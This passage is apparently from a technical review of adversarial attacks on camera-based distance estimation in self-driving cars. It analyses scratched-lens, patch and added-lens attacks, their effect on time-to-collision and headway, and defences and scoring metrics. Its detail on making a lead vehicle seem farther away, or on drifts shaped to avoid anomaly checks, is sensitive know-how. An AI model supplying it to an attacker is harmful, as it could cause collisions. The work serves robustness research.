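The simplest detectors output the distance as a number, like the width or the heading. FCOS3D, a common example, extends the 2D detector FCOS to three dimensions (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*). A later detector, PGD, also estimates uncertainty and relates the distances of the objects in an image to one another.

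No formula connects the output to the car's height in pixels or to its position on the road. The network has presumably learned both cues, but experiments like those of van Dijk and de Croon would be needed to measure how much it relies on each. Without a fixed formula, the design doesn't limit the form of an error, so an attack could multiply the distance, add to it or change it from frame to frame. In PGD, a wrong distance for one car might also affect the distances estimated for the cars around it.

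### Distance from apparent height

Other detectors calculate the distance with the formula for apparent size, Z = f × H / h. The network estimates both the true height H and the height h in the image. For the lead vehicle, 720 × 1.5 / 36 gives 30 m. The detector would output 42 m if it measured the car as 25.7 pixels tall, about 10 pixels too short, or if it measured the 36 pixels correctly but estimated the true height as 2.1 m, roughly the height of a van.

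A one-pixel error in an object's measured height causes a larger distance error when the object is farther away. If the measured height is one pixel too small, the estimate is 9 cm too far at 10 m, 86 cm at 30 m and 3.5 m at 60 m. The distance error from a mistake in the object's true height grows more slowly, in proportion to the distance. Overestimating the true height by 10 cm adds 0.7 m at 10 m, 2 m at 30 m and 4 m at 60 m. *AdvMono3D* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) names GUPNet as a detector that deals with this amplification by estimating the uncertainty of the resulting distance.

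The kind of error depends on which input is wrong. If the network keeps estimating the lead vehicle's true height as 2.1 m, the result is a scale error with a factor of 1.4. If its measured height in the image stays 10.3 pixels too small, the result is a drifting error. The vehicle then appears at 42 m when it is 30 m away and at 24.7 m when it is 20 m away, so the error shrinks from 12 m to 4.7 m and the factor from 1.4 to 1.24.

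Making a vehicle appear closer requires a larger error in its measured pixel height than making it appear farther away by the same distance. For the lead vehicle to appear at 21 m, the detector would have to measure it as 51 pixels tall, 15 more than its actual height in the image.

### Combining several estimates

A detector can also make several distance estimates for the same car and average them, giving more weight to those with less uncertainty. MonoFlex, from 2021, works along these lines. The details differ between detectors, but the standard formula for two independent estimates Z₁ and Z₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ is

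Z = (Z₁ / σ₁² + Z₂ / σ₂²) / (1 / σ₁² + 1 / σ₂²)

Suppose an attack moves one estimate of the distance to the lead vehicle from 30 m to 42 m, with a stated standard deviation of 4 m, while another estimate stays at 30 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. Weighting by inverse variance gives the attacked estimate a quarter of the other's weight. The combined estimate is then 32.4 m, which is 2.4 m too far rather than 12 m.

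This protection depends on the uncertainties, which also come from the network. If the attack swaps them, so that the 42 m estimate has an uncertainty of 2 m and the 30 m estimate has one of 4 m, the combined estimate is 39.6 m. The formula gives a standard deviation of 1.8 m in both cases, although the actual error is 9.6 m with the swap and 2.4 m without it.

Training gives little reason to expect honest uncertainties under attack. Li and colleagues' own detector, for example, learns its distance D and uncertainty σ by minimising

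loss = (√2 / σ) × |D − d| + log σ

where d is the true distance. A small σ makes every metre of error expensive, and a large σ costs something even when the distance is right. For an error of 2 m, the loss is lowest at σ = 2.8 m. The network therefore learns how large its errors usually are on images like those in its training data. An attack can produce errors on images that look ordinary to the network, and an attacker with access to the network can also aim at σ directly.

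Software could still detect that the two estimates disagree. With standard deviations of 4 m and 2 m, the estimates should typically differ by around 4.5 m, and here they differ by 12 m. But both estimates come from the same image and usually share most of the network, so an attack may well shift both in the same direction.

### Building a view from above

Many newer detectors combine images from several cameras into one view from above (bird's-eye view). BEVDet encodes what each part of an image shows as numbers, called features. It predicts depth for every pixel and uses it to place the features on a map of the ground, where a second part of the network detects objects. BEVDepth has the same structure, but it is also trained on distances measured by a laser scanner, which makes its depth estimates more accurate.

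This resembles pseudo-LiDAR, but Lift-Splat-Shoot, the method behind both detectors, predicts a probability for each of a series of distances rather than a single distance. It then spreads the pixel's features over those distances in proportion to their probabilities. If an attack gives 42 m a probability of 60% and leaves 30 m with 40%, the lead vehicle's features appear at both distances. These features still describe a car, whereas a pseudo-LiDAR point has only a position. The detector might output a box at 30 m, at 42 m, or at both.

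DETR3D and PETR need no depth map. DETR3D starts with a set of candidate positions in space, projects each one into the camera images, collects the features there and adjusts the candidate. PETR adds information about 3D position to the image features before it looks for objects. Both detectors still have to infer distance from the image, so the term researchers use for them, "depth-free", can be misleading. In the running scene, a candidate at the true centre of the lead vehicle projects to a point 20 pixel rows below the horizon, and a candidate 12 m farther away projects to a point 15 rows below it. Both points lie on the rear of the car, which covers rows 4 to 40, so only the features can show which candidate is right.

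### Scratched lenses: depth maps compared with boxes

He et al. made a rare comparison of depth networks and box detectors under the same type of attack. They simulated their scratched-lens attack, SLASH, on 892 frames (507 by day and 385 at night) from 33 nuScenes scenes. For each sequence of 3 to 20 frames, they used a computer search to look for the two scratches that shifted one target vehicle's estimated position as far as possible in a chosen direction. The scratches stayed the same throughout the sequence. The search ran separately for each network, so the depth maps and the boxes in the table were attacked with different scratches.

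| Network | Output | Distance shift by day, near and far attack | Distance shift at night, near and far attack | Targets lost, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | depth map | −20.3%, +14.3% | −29.1%, +8.5% | – |
| md4all | depth map | −15.7%, +11.5% | −32.4%, +23.0% | – |
| DCPI-Depth | depth map | −9.3%, +5.0% | −8.8%, +35.9% | – |
| FCOS3D | boxes | −2.1%, +3.4% | −1.7%, +6.5% | 8.1%, 0.2% |
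| PGD | boxes | −2.1%, +2.9% | −1.9%, +6.2% | 5.8%, 0.8% |
| OVM3D | boxes | −4.3%, +3.4% | −7.5%, +8.5% | 6.7%, 0.8% |

The average absolute shift is 17.8% for the depth networks and 4.2% for the detectors, but the ranges overlap. At night, the far attack shifted Monodepth2's estimates no more than OVM3D's.

Shifts of this size can be hard to distinguish from a detector's ordinary errors. At night, OVM3D already placed cars 7.2% too near on clean images. The far attack added 8.5%, so the attacked estimates were on average closer to the truth (1.4% too far) than the clean ones. The near attack increased the existing error to 14.7% too near. For the lead vehicle, whose centre is at 32 m, these average errors would give estimates of 32.4 m under the far attack and 27.3 m under the near attack. For FCOS3D at night, the far attack would give about 34 m. None of these results comes close to the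 12 m of the standard attack. A later section examines whether an error of 8.5% would change braking.

Each network had its own scratches, but He et al. also tried every scratch on all six networks, using front-camera images taken at night. The results suggest that the detectors were not moved less simply because the search worked less well on them. In seven of nine combinations, scratches made for a detector moved a depth network more than they moved that detector. For example, scratches made for FCOS3D moved its own boxes by 3.8% but moved DCPI-Depth's depth maps by 15.6%.

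Another reservation is that He and colleagues average the depth map over a rectangle, so a streak that changes only the background inside it still affects the average. This could explain part of the gap, though probably not a factor of four.

He and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the detectors are less sensitive because their features describe whole objects and because they have learned typical sizes for each class. The formula for apparent size shows why this could help. A streak across a car changes many pixels but doesn't necessarily change where the car begins and ends, and the network has learned roughly how tall a car is.

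### Lost targets

The loss rates in the table are low partly because the search heavily penalized losing the target. Its aim was to shift the estimated distance of a car that the detector still found. An attacker who wanted the car to vanish would drop the penalty. The distance shifts exclude frames in which the target was lost, since those frames have no box to measure.

When scratches were tried on a detector they were not made for, lost targets were far more common. Scratches made for the depth networks caused the detectors to lose between 13% and 52% of the targets at night. The distances of the remaining boxes changed by at most 1.4%. Scratches made for one detector and tried on another caused it to lose between 7.5% and 21% of the targets. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses may therefore be more likely to make an obstacle disappear than to move it, as happened with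 Cheng and colleagues' patches and PointPillars.

The physical tests used OVM3D and produced larger effects than the simulation. With the target car standing still, the largest shifts in estimated distance, relative to a clean camera next to the scratched one, were −10.7% by day and +16.9% at night. A shift of +16.9% would put the centre of the lead vehicle at 37.4 m instead of 32 m. The shift depended strongly on the angle of the light.

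When the headlights pointed straight at the camera at night, the car went undetected in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6.1% of frames from the clean one. The light had overexposed the image around the car. With high beams, the car went undetected in every frame from both cameras.

A scratch also has to work on cars that the attacker has never seen. He et al. tested this only for depth networks. On new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect.

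Their tests of defences also used a depth network, md4all. Two programs that remove lens flare reduced the far shift at night from 23.0% to 21.5% and 19.6%. They raised the processing time per frame from about 15 ms to 170 ms and 50 ms respectively, while the camera in the running scene delivers a new frame every 50 ms. Training md4all on scratched images barely helped, because the search then found new scratches that gave the retrained network a far shift of 20.2%. Adding a second camera isn't a reliable defence either. A commercial stereo camera with a scratched cover over one lens reported a surface about 2 m away when the real one was at 21 m.

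### Attacks on different detector designs

Xie and colleagues attacked a much wider range of detectors, 17 versions from seven families. These include all the designs described above except the height formula and the weighted average. They measured the results on nuScenes with two scores. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision for each object class. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) runs from 0 to 1. Half of it is mAP, and the other half reflects errors in the position, size, heading, speed and a few other attributes of the boxes that match an object.

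One group of attacks changed the whole image, but no colour value by more than 5, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255. Another group placed a patch on each object, scaled to between 0.1 and 0.4 of the object's size in the image. Both groups included attacks that tried to change the predicted class of the objects and attacks that tried to change their predicted position, heading and speed. These attacks used the detector's internals.

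| Detector | NDS without attack | NDS under attack, average | mAP, image attack on class | mAP, image attack on position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.395 | 0.134 | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| PGD | 0.409 | 0.144 | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| BEVDet | 0.386 | 0.127 | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| BEVDepth | 0.417 | 0.153 | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| DETR3D | 0.434 | 0.195 | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| PETR | 0.455 | 0.153 | 8.8% | 8.4% |

The scores with and without attack are not strictly comparable, because Xie and colleagues ran the attacks on a small subset of nuScenes to save computing time, while the scores without attack come from the full validation set. This doesn't affect comparisons between attacked detectors.

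The designs differ most clearly in how they respond to attacks on position. FCOS3D and PGD, which work on one image at a time, did worse under attacks on position than under attacks on class. BEVDet, BEVDepth and DETR3D did worse under attacks on class. Xie and colleagues conclude that representing the scene from above makes a detector more robust against attacks on position, but not against attacks on class.

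Comparing BEVDet and BEVDepth gives the best evidence that accurate depth helps, because according to Xie and colleagues the two differ only in how they estimate depth. In the versions with the smaller image network (ResNet-50), the average score under attack was 0.107 for BEVDet and 0.149 for BEVDepth, a difference of 40%. In the larger versions shown in the table, the difference was 21%. Without an attack it was about 8% for both sizes, so accurate depth mattered more under attack than in normal use. PGD also did better than FCOS3D on average, but by less than 8%.

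The evidence that depth-free detectors are more robust is weaker. DETR3D had the best average in the table, but PETR, which is also depth-free, did no better than BEVDepth. DETR3D also received images with about eight times as many pixels as BEVDet and BEVDepth did, which could matter as much as the missing depth map. Under AutoPGD, a stronger attack, DETR3D scored 0.137, behind the detectors PGD (0.170) and FCOS3D (0.156). Xie and colleagues say only that depth-free designs have the potential to be more robust, and their data don't support a stronger claim.

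### Patches that work on unfamiliar detectors

Xie and colleagues also made a single patch for many scenes and tested it on detectors whose internals they had not used. They compared it with a random patch of the same size to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object. A patch made for FCOS3D lowered mAP from 25.2% to 6.8% for PETR, from 23.8% to 14.1% for BEVDepth and from 30.1% to 22.7% for DETR3D.

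A patch made for PGD on nuScenes also worked on KITTI. For the easiest objects, the score was 64.4% without a patch, 53.6% with a random patch and 44.2% with the attack patch. Just over half of the drop therefore came from covering the objects.

These patches were designed to make the detectors classify cars as pedestrians and everything else as cars. The benchmark counts a car labeled "pedestrian" as a missed car, but a system that brakes for both cars and pedestrians would still have an obstacle at the right distance. The wrong label could change the distance in a detector that uses the height formula. If the network assumed a pedestrian height of 1.7 m, it would place the lead vehicle at 34 m.

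He and colleagues cite a more recent paper, *Physically Realizable Adversarial Creating Attack against Vision-based BEV Space 3D Object Detection* by J. Wang, F. Li and colleagues (2025), which attacks bird's-eye-view detectors with posters on the road surface. He and colleagues note that the patch from π-Jack, an attack on depth networks covered in a later section, also affected 3D object detection.

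### Detectors that use earlier frames

Some of the detectors that Xie and colleagues tested combine the current image with earlier ones. When the attack changed only the current image, using the earlier ones raised the average score of the smaller BEVDepth from 0.149 to 0.214 and that of the smaller BEVDet from 0.107 to 0.159.

A patch on a car or a scratch on a lens, however, affects many frames in a row. Xie and colleagues tested this case with BEVFormer, another depth-free detector, and got mixed results. Using earlier frames lowered the larger version's score under attack from 0.159 to 0.145. It raised the smaller version's score under attack from 0.132 to 0.159, but the gain without an attack was much bigger, from 0.262 to 0.479. The error in the detector's internal map of the scene rose from 0.11 in the first attacked frame to 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28.

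### An attack aimed at depth

AdvMono3D, by Li and colleagues, presents both an attack and a defence. A monocular detector learns three tasks: finding the object in the image, estimating the size and heading of its box, and estimating its distance. The attack targets each task in turn. Li and colleagues tested it on KITTI with four detectors, including GUPNet.

The table shows average precision for cars of moderate difficulty. The lead vehicle would belong to this group because it is 36 pixels tall, and KITTI's easy group requires at least 40. The comparison attack, projected gradient descent, is a standard method unrelated to the detector PGD.

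| Detector | No attack | Projected gradient descent | AdvMono3D attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUPNet | 16.4% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| MonoDLE | 12.3% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| MonoDDE | 16.3% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| DID-M3D | 17.1% | 3.0% | 1.4% |

GUPNet's estimate of its own uncertainty evidently did not prevent the attack from working. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from wrong distance estimates, because the attack also disturbed the other two tasks and Li and colleagues don't report distance errors. A score of 1% could mean that the detector lost nearly all the cars, or that it found most of them but placed them a metre or two from their true positions.

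As a defence, training on attacked images raised GUPNet's score under the AdvMono3D attack from 1.0% to 4.9% but lowered its score on clean images from 16.4% to 13.6%. The paper's own detector, which also learns to remove the added noise and switches this step on at random, scored 8.0% under attack and 14.9% on clean images.

### Why overlap scores overstate the harm

KITTI requires an overlap of 70% for cars, as cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* sets out. If a box has the right size and heading but lies d metres too far along the length of a car L metres long, the overlap is

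overlap = (L − d) / (L + d)

For a 4 m car, a shift of 0.70 m gives 70.2%, which just passes, so the limit is the 0.71 m mentioned earlier. That is 2.2% of the distance to the lead vehicle. The limit in metres is the same at every distance, so the percentage error allowed shrinks as cars get farther away.

A box that fails counts as both a false detection and a missed car. If an attack moved every box by 1 m, the detector's score could fall almost to zero, even though a lead vehicle 30 m away would still appear at 31 m.

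*Improving Distant 3D Object Detection Using 2D Box Supervision* (2024) reports that DID-M3D, without any attack, reaches an mAP of only 0.43% on KITTI objects more than 40 m away. An attack could hardly lower that score, however much it changed the boxes, so mAP is a poor measure of an attack's effect on distant cars.

nuScenes avoids overlap and matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground. This is more lenient for long, thin errors, since the limits run from 0.5 m to 4 m. A box 12 m too far away still counts as missing, so the scores in Xie and colleagues' study can't distinguish the standard attack from a car that has vanished.

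### A score that tolerates distance errors

*LET-3D-AP* (2022) proposes a score, "longitudinal error tolerant" average precision, that treats errors in distance separately from other errors. The longitudinal error is the part of the position error along the line of sight from the camera to the object. Camera-based detectors make their largest errors in this direction.

The score allows a longitudinal error up to a limit T, usually a percentage of the true distance, with a minimum in metres for nearby objects. If the error is below T, the calculation slides the box along its line of sight to the point closest to the true centre before checking the overlap. A box can still fail if its size or heading is wrong or it is too far to the side.

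A stricter variant, LET-3D-APL, gives each matching box a credit of

a = 1 − |e| / T

where e is the longitudinal error. The rest of the box, 1 − a, counts as a false detection. With a tolerance of 10%, T is 3.2 m for the lead vehicle. The table applies the ordinary KITTI test and both new scores to a box that is correct except for its distance.

| Case | Distance error | Ordinary overlap | Result at 70% | LET-3D-AP | Credit in LET-3D-APL |
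|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small error | 1.0 m | 60% | fails | counts fully | 0.69 |
| FCOS3D's mean far shift at night | 2.1 m | 32% | fails | counts fully | 0.35 |
| OVM3D's mean far shift at night | 2.7 m | 19% | fails | counts fully | 0.15 |
| Standard attack | 12 m | 0% | fails | fails | 0 |
| No box | – | – | fails | fails | 0 |

The ordinary test does not distinguish the five cases. LET-3D-AP separates the standard attack from the much smaller shifts that He and colleagues measured, and LET-3D-APL also ranks the smaller shifts. Neither metric distinguishes a box placed 12 m too far away from a missing box, because a 12 m error is outside the tolerance.

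The scores differ widely in practice. *LET-3D-AP* reports that, with a tolerance of 10%, the best camera-based detectors can outperform popular detectors that use a laser scanner. Much of their usual deficit therefore comes from distance errors of a few metres rather than missed objects. Waymo used the variant with partial credit to rank entries in its 2022 competition for camera-only detectors, according to its *3d camera only detection*.

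For evaluating attacks, the main shortcoming of both variants is that they ignore the direction of the distance error. They treat a box 2 m too near the same as a box 2 m too far away, although only the far error overstates the remaining distance. A study of attacks would need to report the signed distance error and the share of lost targets alongside any of these scores. He and colleagues report both, while Xie and colleagues and Li and colleagues publish only benchmark scores and related averages.

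## Closing speed and time to collision

A braking system needs to know how fast the gap is shrinking as well as how large it is. In the depth map and box designs, the software can calculate the closing speed from two range readings, M₁ and M₂, that are Δt seconds apart:

closing speed = (M₁ − M₂) / Δt

A positive result means the gap is shrinking. Dividing the latest range by the closing speed gives the time to collision (TTC), which is how long the range would take to reach zero if neither car changed speed. In the running scene, that is 30 m divided by 10 m/s, or 3.0 s.

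### Noise in the speed

Small random errors in range cause large errors in speed. If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the speed has an error with standard deviation

√2 × σ / Δt

For a σ of 0.3 m, which is 1% of the distance to the lead vehicle, this comes to 8.5 m/s between consecutive frames (0.05 s apart), almost as much as the closing speed. With readings one second apart, it is only 0.4 m/s, but the estimate lags because it is an average over the last second. If the lead vehicle has been braking at 6 m/s² for a second, the estimated closing speed is 3 m/s too low. Tracking filters, the subject of the next section, are a more refined way to balance noise against delay.

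The formula assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. A constant error cancels when the software subtracts one reading from the other, so even a large constant error can distort the speed estimate less than a small error that changes between frames.

### Three errors that all read 42 m

With R as the true distance and v as the true closing speed, the three kinds of error give the following results.

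Scale error: TTC = (s × R) / (s × v) = R / v

Offset error: TTC = (R + b) / v

Drifting error: TTC = (R + b) / (v − r)

Here r is the rate, in metres per second, at which the added distance b grows. A scale error multiplies the range and the closing speed by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the time to collision (TTC). An offset error leaves the closing speed v correct and changes the TTC by b / v. A drifting error affects both the range and the closing speed.

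The table applies these formulas to the lead vehicle. It also includes the headway time, which is discussed below.

| Error | Range | Closing speed | TTC | TTC one second later | Headway time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 10 m/s | 3.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Far scale, factor 1.4 | 42 m | 14 m/s | 3.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.1 s |
| Far offset, +12 m | 42 m | 10 m/s | 4.2 s | 3.2 s | 2.1 s |
| Far drift, +12 m and growing by 3 m/s | 42 m | 7 m/s | 6.0 s | 5.0 s | 2.1 s |
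| Near scale, factor 0.7 | 21 m | 7 m/s | 3.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.05 s |
| Near offset, −9 m | 21 m | 10 m/s | 2.1 s | 1.1 s | 1.05 s |
| Near drift, −9 m and growing by 3 m/s | 21 m | 13 m/s | 1.6 s | 0.6 s | 1.05 s |

At impact, when the true distance is zero, the far scale error would also give an estimated range of zero, but the offset would still give 12 m and the drift 21 m.

The drift is the most harmful of the three far errors, although 3 m/s is only 15 cm per frame, half the random error assumed above. It also distorts the closing speed and TTC before the range is noticeably wrong. When the drift begins, the estimated range is still 30 m, but the estimated closing speed has already fallen to 7 m/s and the TTC has risen to 4.3 s. If the added distance grows at 10 m/s or more, the gap appears constant or widening, and the software predicts no collision.

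A scale error still gives the wrong speed for the lead vehicle. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the estimated closing speed is 14 m/s, the lead vehicle's speed is calculated as 6 m/s instead of 10 m/s. A scale factor of 2 would make the lead vehicle appear stationary, and a larger factor would make it appear to be driving backwards.

The effect of a distortion error depends on how the software reduces the object to one range. If it always uses the same part of the car, the result is one of the cases above. If the depth estimate places half of the car's rear 12 m too far away and the software switches from the correct half to the displaced one, the range jumps by 12 m. Between two consecutive frames, that looks like the car moving away from the camera at more than 200 m/s.

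### Headway time

Headway time is the range divided by the car's own speed, or the time the car would take to cover the gap if the lead vehicle stopped instantly. The car measures its own speed at the wheels, so an altered image doesn't affect it. No speed error offsets the range error, so all three far errors raise the headway time from 1.5 s to 2.1 s.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats acceleration as dangerous when the headway time is below a safety limit of about 2 to 3 s and the car is faster than the one ahead. With a limit of 2 s, any of the far errors in the table would raise the estimated headway time in the running scene from below the limit to above it. A scale error can therefore make the following distance look adequate even when it leaves the TTC correct.

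### Speed from another source

The scale factor cancels only if the range and the speed both contain it. Suppose a car combines the camera's range of 42 m with a correct closing speed of 10 m/s from a radar. The TTC is 4.2 s, the same as with an offset error, so the better speed measurement makes the TTC worse. Using the radar's range as well would correct the TTC, but some systems average the two sensors' ranges. If the average is 36 m, halfway between the two, and the speed comes from the radar alone, the TTC is 3.6 s.

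openpilot has a similar weakness without a radar, because its network outputs range and relative speed as separate numbers. Zhou, Chen and colleagues attacked these outputs by altering the camera images during the drive. On a Lexus on the road, they ran two copies of the network side by side, one on the original images and one on the altered ones. The altered images increased the range by 15.3 m on average.

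The TTC depends on the speed output as well as that figure. If the lead vehicle appeared at 45.3 m, the TTC would be 4.5 s with a correct speed output, 3.0 s if the speed output rose by the same factor as the range, and 6.5 s if it fell to 7 m/s. The range error is more likely to drift than to stay at a fixed factor, because the attack acts on the slope of the predicted range over time. It is designed this way because a sudden jump might trigger software that looks for anomalies.

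### A factor that changes with distance

Real attacks rarely multiply the distance by the same factor all the way in. If the factor depends on the true distance, the result is

estimated TTC = true TTC / (1 + e)

where e is the percentage by which the factor rises when the true distance rises by 1%. For a constant factor, e is zero. If the factor gets larger as the car comes closer, e is negative and the TTC is too long.

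The scratched lens cover that He and colleagues tested on an approaching car had this effect in the strongest far case. As a simplification of the measured curve, suppose the factor rises evenly from 1.0 at 30 m to 1.3 at 20 m, then falls evenly to 1.0 at 15 m, and the closing speed is 10 m/s as in the running scene. At a true distance of 25 m, the estimated range is 28.8 m but falls at only 4 m/s, which gives a TTC of 7.2 s instead of 2.5 s. The range error is less than 4 m, a third of the error in the standard attack, yet the TTC is almost three times the true value.

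Below 20 m, the TTC error reverses. At a true distance of 17.5 m, the estimated range is still too long, at 20.1 m, but it now shrinks at 22 m/s, so the estimated TTC is 0.9 s instead of 1.75 s. The software would get a late warning that exaggerates the urgency.

An error that makes the car seem too far away can even shorten the TTC from the start. This happens when a detector that uses apparent height always measures the car 10.3 pixels too short, the drifting error described in the previous section. At 30 m it estimates 42 m, but the error shrinks so quickly as the car approaches that the estimated closing speed is 19.6 m/s and the TTC 2.1 s. The same happens when a network that estimates distance from the car's position on the road always places the tyres 11.3 rows too close to the horizon. A single estimate of 42 m can therefore occur with a TTC well below the true value, equal to it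 or far above it.

### An attack that starts midway

Even a constant scale error disturbs the TTC when it begins. Suppose the factor jumps from 1.0 to 1.4 when the lead vehicle is 30 m away, and the software calculates speed from readings one second apart. The earlier reading was 40 m and the new one is 42 m, so the gap appears to widen at 2 m/s. The software detects no approach for the next half second, and the TTC stays above 14 s for the half second after that. The TTC becomes correct only when both readings contain the factor, by which time it is 2.0 s and a third of the time to react has passed.

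The reverse happens when the attack stops. If the factor disappears at a true distance of 20 m, the estimated range falls from 42 m to 20 m over the one-second interval, giving a closing speed of 22 m/s and a TTC of 0.9 s instead of 2.0 s. A shorter interval would shorten both disturbances but make the speed estimate noisier.

Such sudden changes are realistic for scratched lenses because the error depends on a bright light. The error could start when a lead vehicle switches on its lights and end at a bend in the road.

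### A lens in front of the camera

The physical attack closest to a pure scale error places an extra lens a few centimetres in front of the camera, as in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024). A concave lens makes objects seen through it look smaller and therefore farther away, and a convex lens makes them look larger and closer.

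If the lens covers the whole image, it reduces the car's height in pixels and the distance of its tyres from the horizon by the same factor. Both formulas for distance then give a result that is too large by that factor. For a concave lens and an object many metres away, the optical model in the study comes close to

factor = 1 + (d − f_c) / F

where d is the gap between the two lenses, f_c the focal length of the camera and F that of the added lens, without its minus sign. In one setup these were 12 cm, 2.6 cm and 30 cm, which gives a factor of 1.31. The full model varies only between 1.308 at 6 m and 1.311 at 12 m, so in theory this is almost exactly a scale error.

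The measurements only partly agree. Zhou, Yan and colleagues took pictures at three distances with a phone and a test car's camera, and estimated depth with Monodepth2. The last column in the table gives the TTC calculated from their readings at 12 m and 6 m, assuming an approach at 10 m/s. The true TTC is 0.60 s.

| Camera | Added lens | Estimate at 12 m | Estimate at 9 m | Estimate at 6 m | TTC at 6 m |
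|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical model | concave | 15.73 m | 11.79 m | 7.85 m | 0.60 s |
| Phone | none | 12.67 m | 9.94 m | 6.89 m | 0.72 s |
| Phone | concave | 15.90 m | 11.57 m | 7.78 m | 0.57 s |
| Test car | none | 11.67 m | 8.60 m | 6.50 m | 0.75 s |
| Test car | concave | 13.07 m | 9.64 m | 5.10 m | 0.38 s |

On the phone, the estimates with the lens are between 1.29 and 1.33 times the true distance, so they are close to proportional. But the network was also inaccurate without the lens. The estimates with the lens are 1.13 times the clean estimates at 6 m, rising to 1.25 times at 12 m, so the lens and the network's ordinary errors happen to combine into nearly a scale error. The TTC is more accurate with the lens than without it.

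On the test car, the errors are not proportional to distance. The lens made the vehicle appear too far away at 12 m and 9 m but too near at 6 m, and the resulting TTC is more than a third too short. The phone's errors were not always proportional either. With a stronger lens at the same gap, its factors were 1.15, 1.51 and 1.39 at 6, 9 and 12 m, although the model predicts about 1.46 at all three distances.

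Zhou, Yan and colleagues attribute much of the deviation to blur, since the lens and the rest of the image cannot both be in focus. Another likely cause is that the lens covered only part of the image in these setups. A car that shrinks while the road around it stays the same gives the network conflicting cues. Their tests on edited KITTI images support this. Cropping the whole image to 60%, which enlarges everything in it, reduced Monodepth2's distance estimate for a vehicle from 21.1 m to 14.0 m, a factor of 0.66 where exact proportionality would give 0.60. Shrinking only a circular area to 60% raised the estimate for another vehicle only from 14.0 m to 14.8 m, a factor of 1.06 instead of 1.67. This fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that apparent size alone has little influence on the estimate.

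The estimates deviated from the optical model by an average of 11.5% across all the concave lenses and 29.8% across the convex ones. The convex average excludes cases in which blur kept the object detector from finding the car. All of these estimates were made at single distances of 12 m or less. Nobody appears to have recorded a continuous approach through such a lens, so the claim that TTC stays correct under this attack is still a prediction from optics.

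Software could check for a lens over the whole image by comparing the car's own speed with the speed at which parked cars and road signs ahead appear to approach. The two should be equal, but with a factor of 1.31, a parked car would appear to approach at 26 m/s while the wheel sensors measure 20 m/s.

### TTC from the growth of the image

A camera can also measure TTC without estimating distance. By the formula for apparent size, h = f × H / Z, an object's image grows as the distance Z shrinks. If g is the growth in pixels per second, then

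TTC = h / g

The focal length, the true height and the distance all cancel. The rear of the lead vehicle is 36 pixels tall and grows by 12 pixels per second, which gives 3.0 s. For two images Δt apart, the equivalent formula is

TTC = Δt / (h₂ / h₁ − 1)

One second before the start of the scene, the lead vehicle was 40 m away and 27 pixels tall. Over that second it grew to 36 pixels, a ratio of 1.33, so the TTC is again 3.0 s.

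The idea predates neural networks. *Event-Aided Time-to-Collision Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) traces it to D. N. Lee, who argued that time to collision (TTC) gives a driver enough information to adjust speed when approaching an obstacle. Later researchers calculated TTC from optical flow, the movement of each point between two images. The points on an approaching object spread outwards, and the rate of spreading gives the TTC.

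Networks can also learn the relationship. *Binary TTC* (2021) uses the ratio of an object's depths in two frames, which corresponds to a simple enlargement of the image. In *Forecasting Time-to-Collision from Monocular Video* (2019), Manglik, Weng and Ohn-Bar trained a network to predict the time until a pedestrian comes close to a suitcase-shaped robot, without estimating depth or speed first. The network's average error on indoor videos was 0.75 s, which would be a quarter of the TTC in the running scene.

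At least one recent method still uses depth. *MobileNeTTT* (2026) runs a depth network on successive images and uses the depth estimates to calculate the time until an object passes the camera. A constant scale error would cancel out in this calculation, but an offset or a drift would not.

Image growth is a useful check on attacked depth because a depth error does not automatically affect it. Suppose the lead vehicle is 30 m away, the gap is closing at 10 m/s, and the depth map adds a fixed offset that places the vehicle at 42 m. Dividing the estimated range by the closing speed gives a TTC of 4.2 s, but the growth of the car's outline still gives the correct 3.0 s. A fixed lens over the whole image does not affect this check either, because it shrinks the car's height and growth rate by the same factor, and the TTC depends only on their ratio.

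The main practical difficulty is measuring the lead vehicle's growth precisely, because it grows by only 0.6 pixels per frame. Even over a full second, measuring it as 35 pixels tall instead of 36 changes the TTC from 3.0 s to 3.4 s. This is one reason to use event cameras, which track motion more finely because they register brightness changes at each pixel instead of recording whole frames. *Toward Deep Representation Learning for Event-Enhanced Visual Autonomous Perception* (2026) combines event and frame cameras in a learned TTC estimator for driving and reports much lower errors than earlier methods that did not use learning.

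Attacks can also corrupt the TTC from image growth. If the measured outline always misses the same number of pixels, its height is wrong but its growth is right, and the TTC is too short, as it is for the detector that uses apparent height. A lens that moves during the drive can also cause an error, and Zhou, Yan and colleagues mounted theirs on a motorised slide. If the factor by which the lens shrinks the image rises by 10% per second, the TTC from image growth is 4.3 s instead of 3.0 s. The TTC from range would be wrong by the same amount, so comparing the two would not reveal the attack.

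The streak from a scratched lens could have a similar effect, though He and colleagues did not test this. In their optical model, the streak follows the light of the approaching car, but its length in the image stays constant. A method that mistook the streak for part of the car would therefore measure too little growth.

### Attacks on learned motion estimates

Published attacks aimed directly at learned TTC estimates in driving are hard to find. The closest case comes from research on fly vision. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested several networks on short rendered videos of a sphere or cube that either hit the viewer or narrowly missed. The networks included a model of the fruit fly's motion-detecting cells and RAFT, a widely used optical flow network. A small additional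 network used their activity to classify each approach as a hit or a miss.

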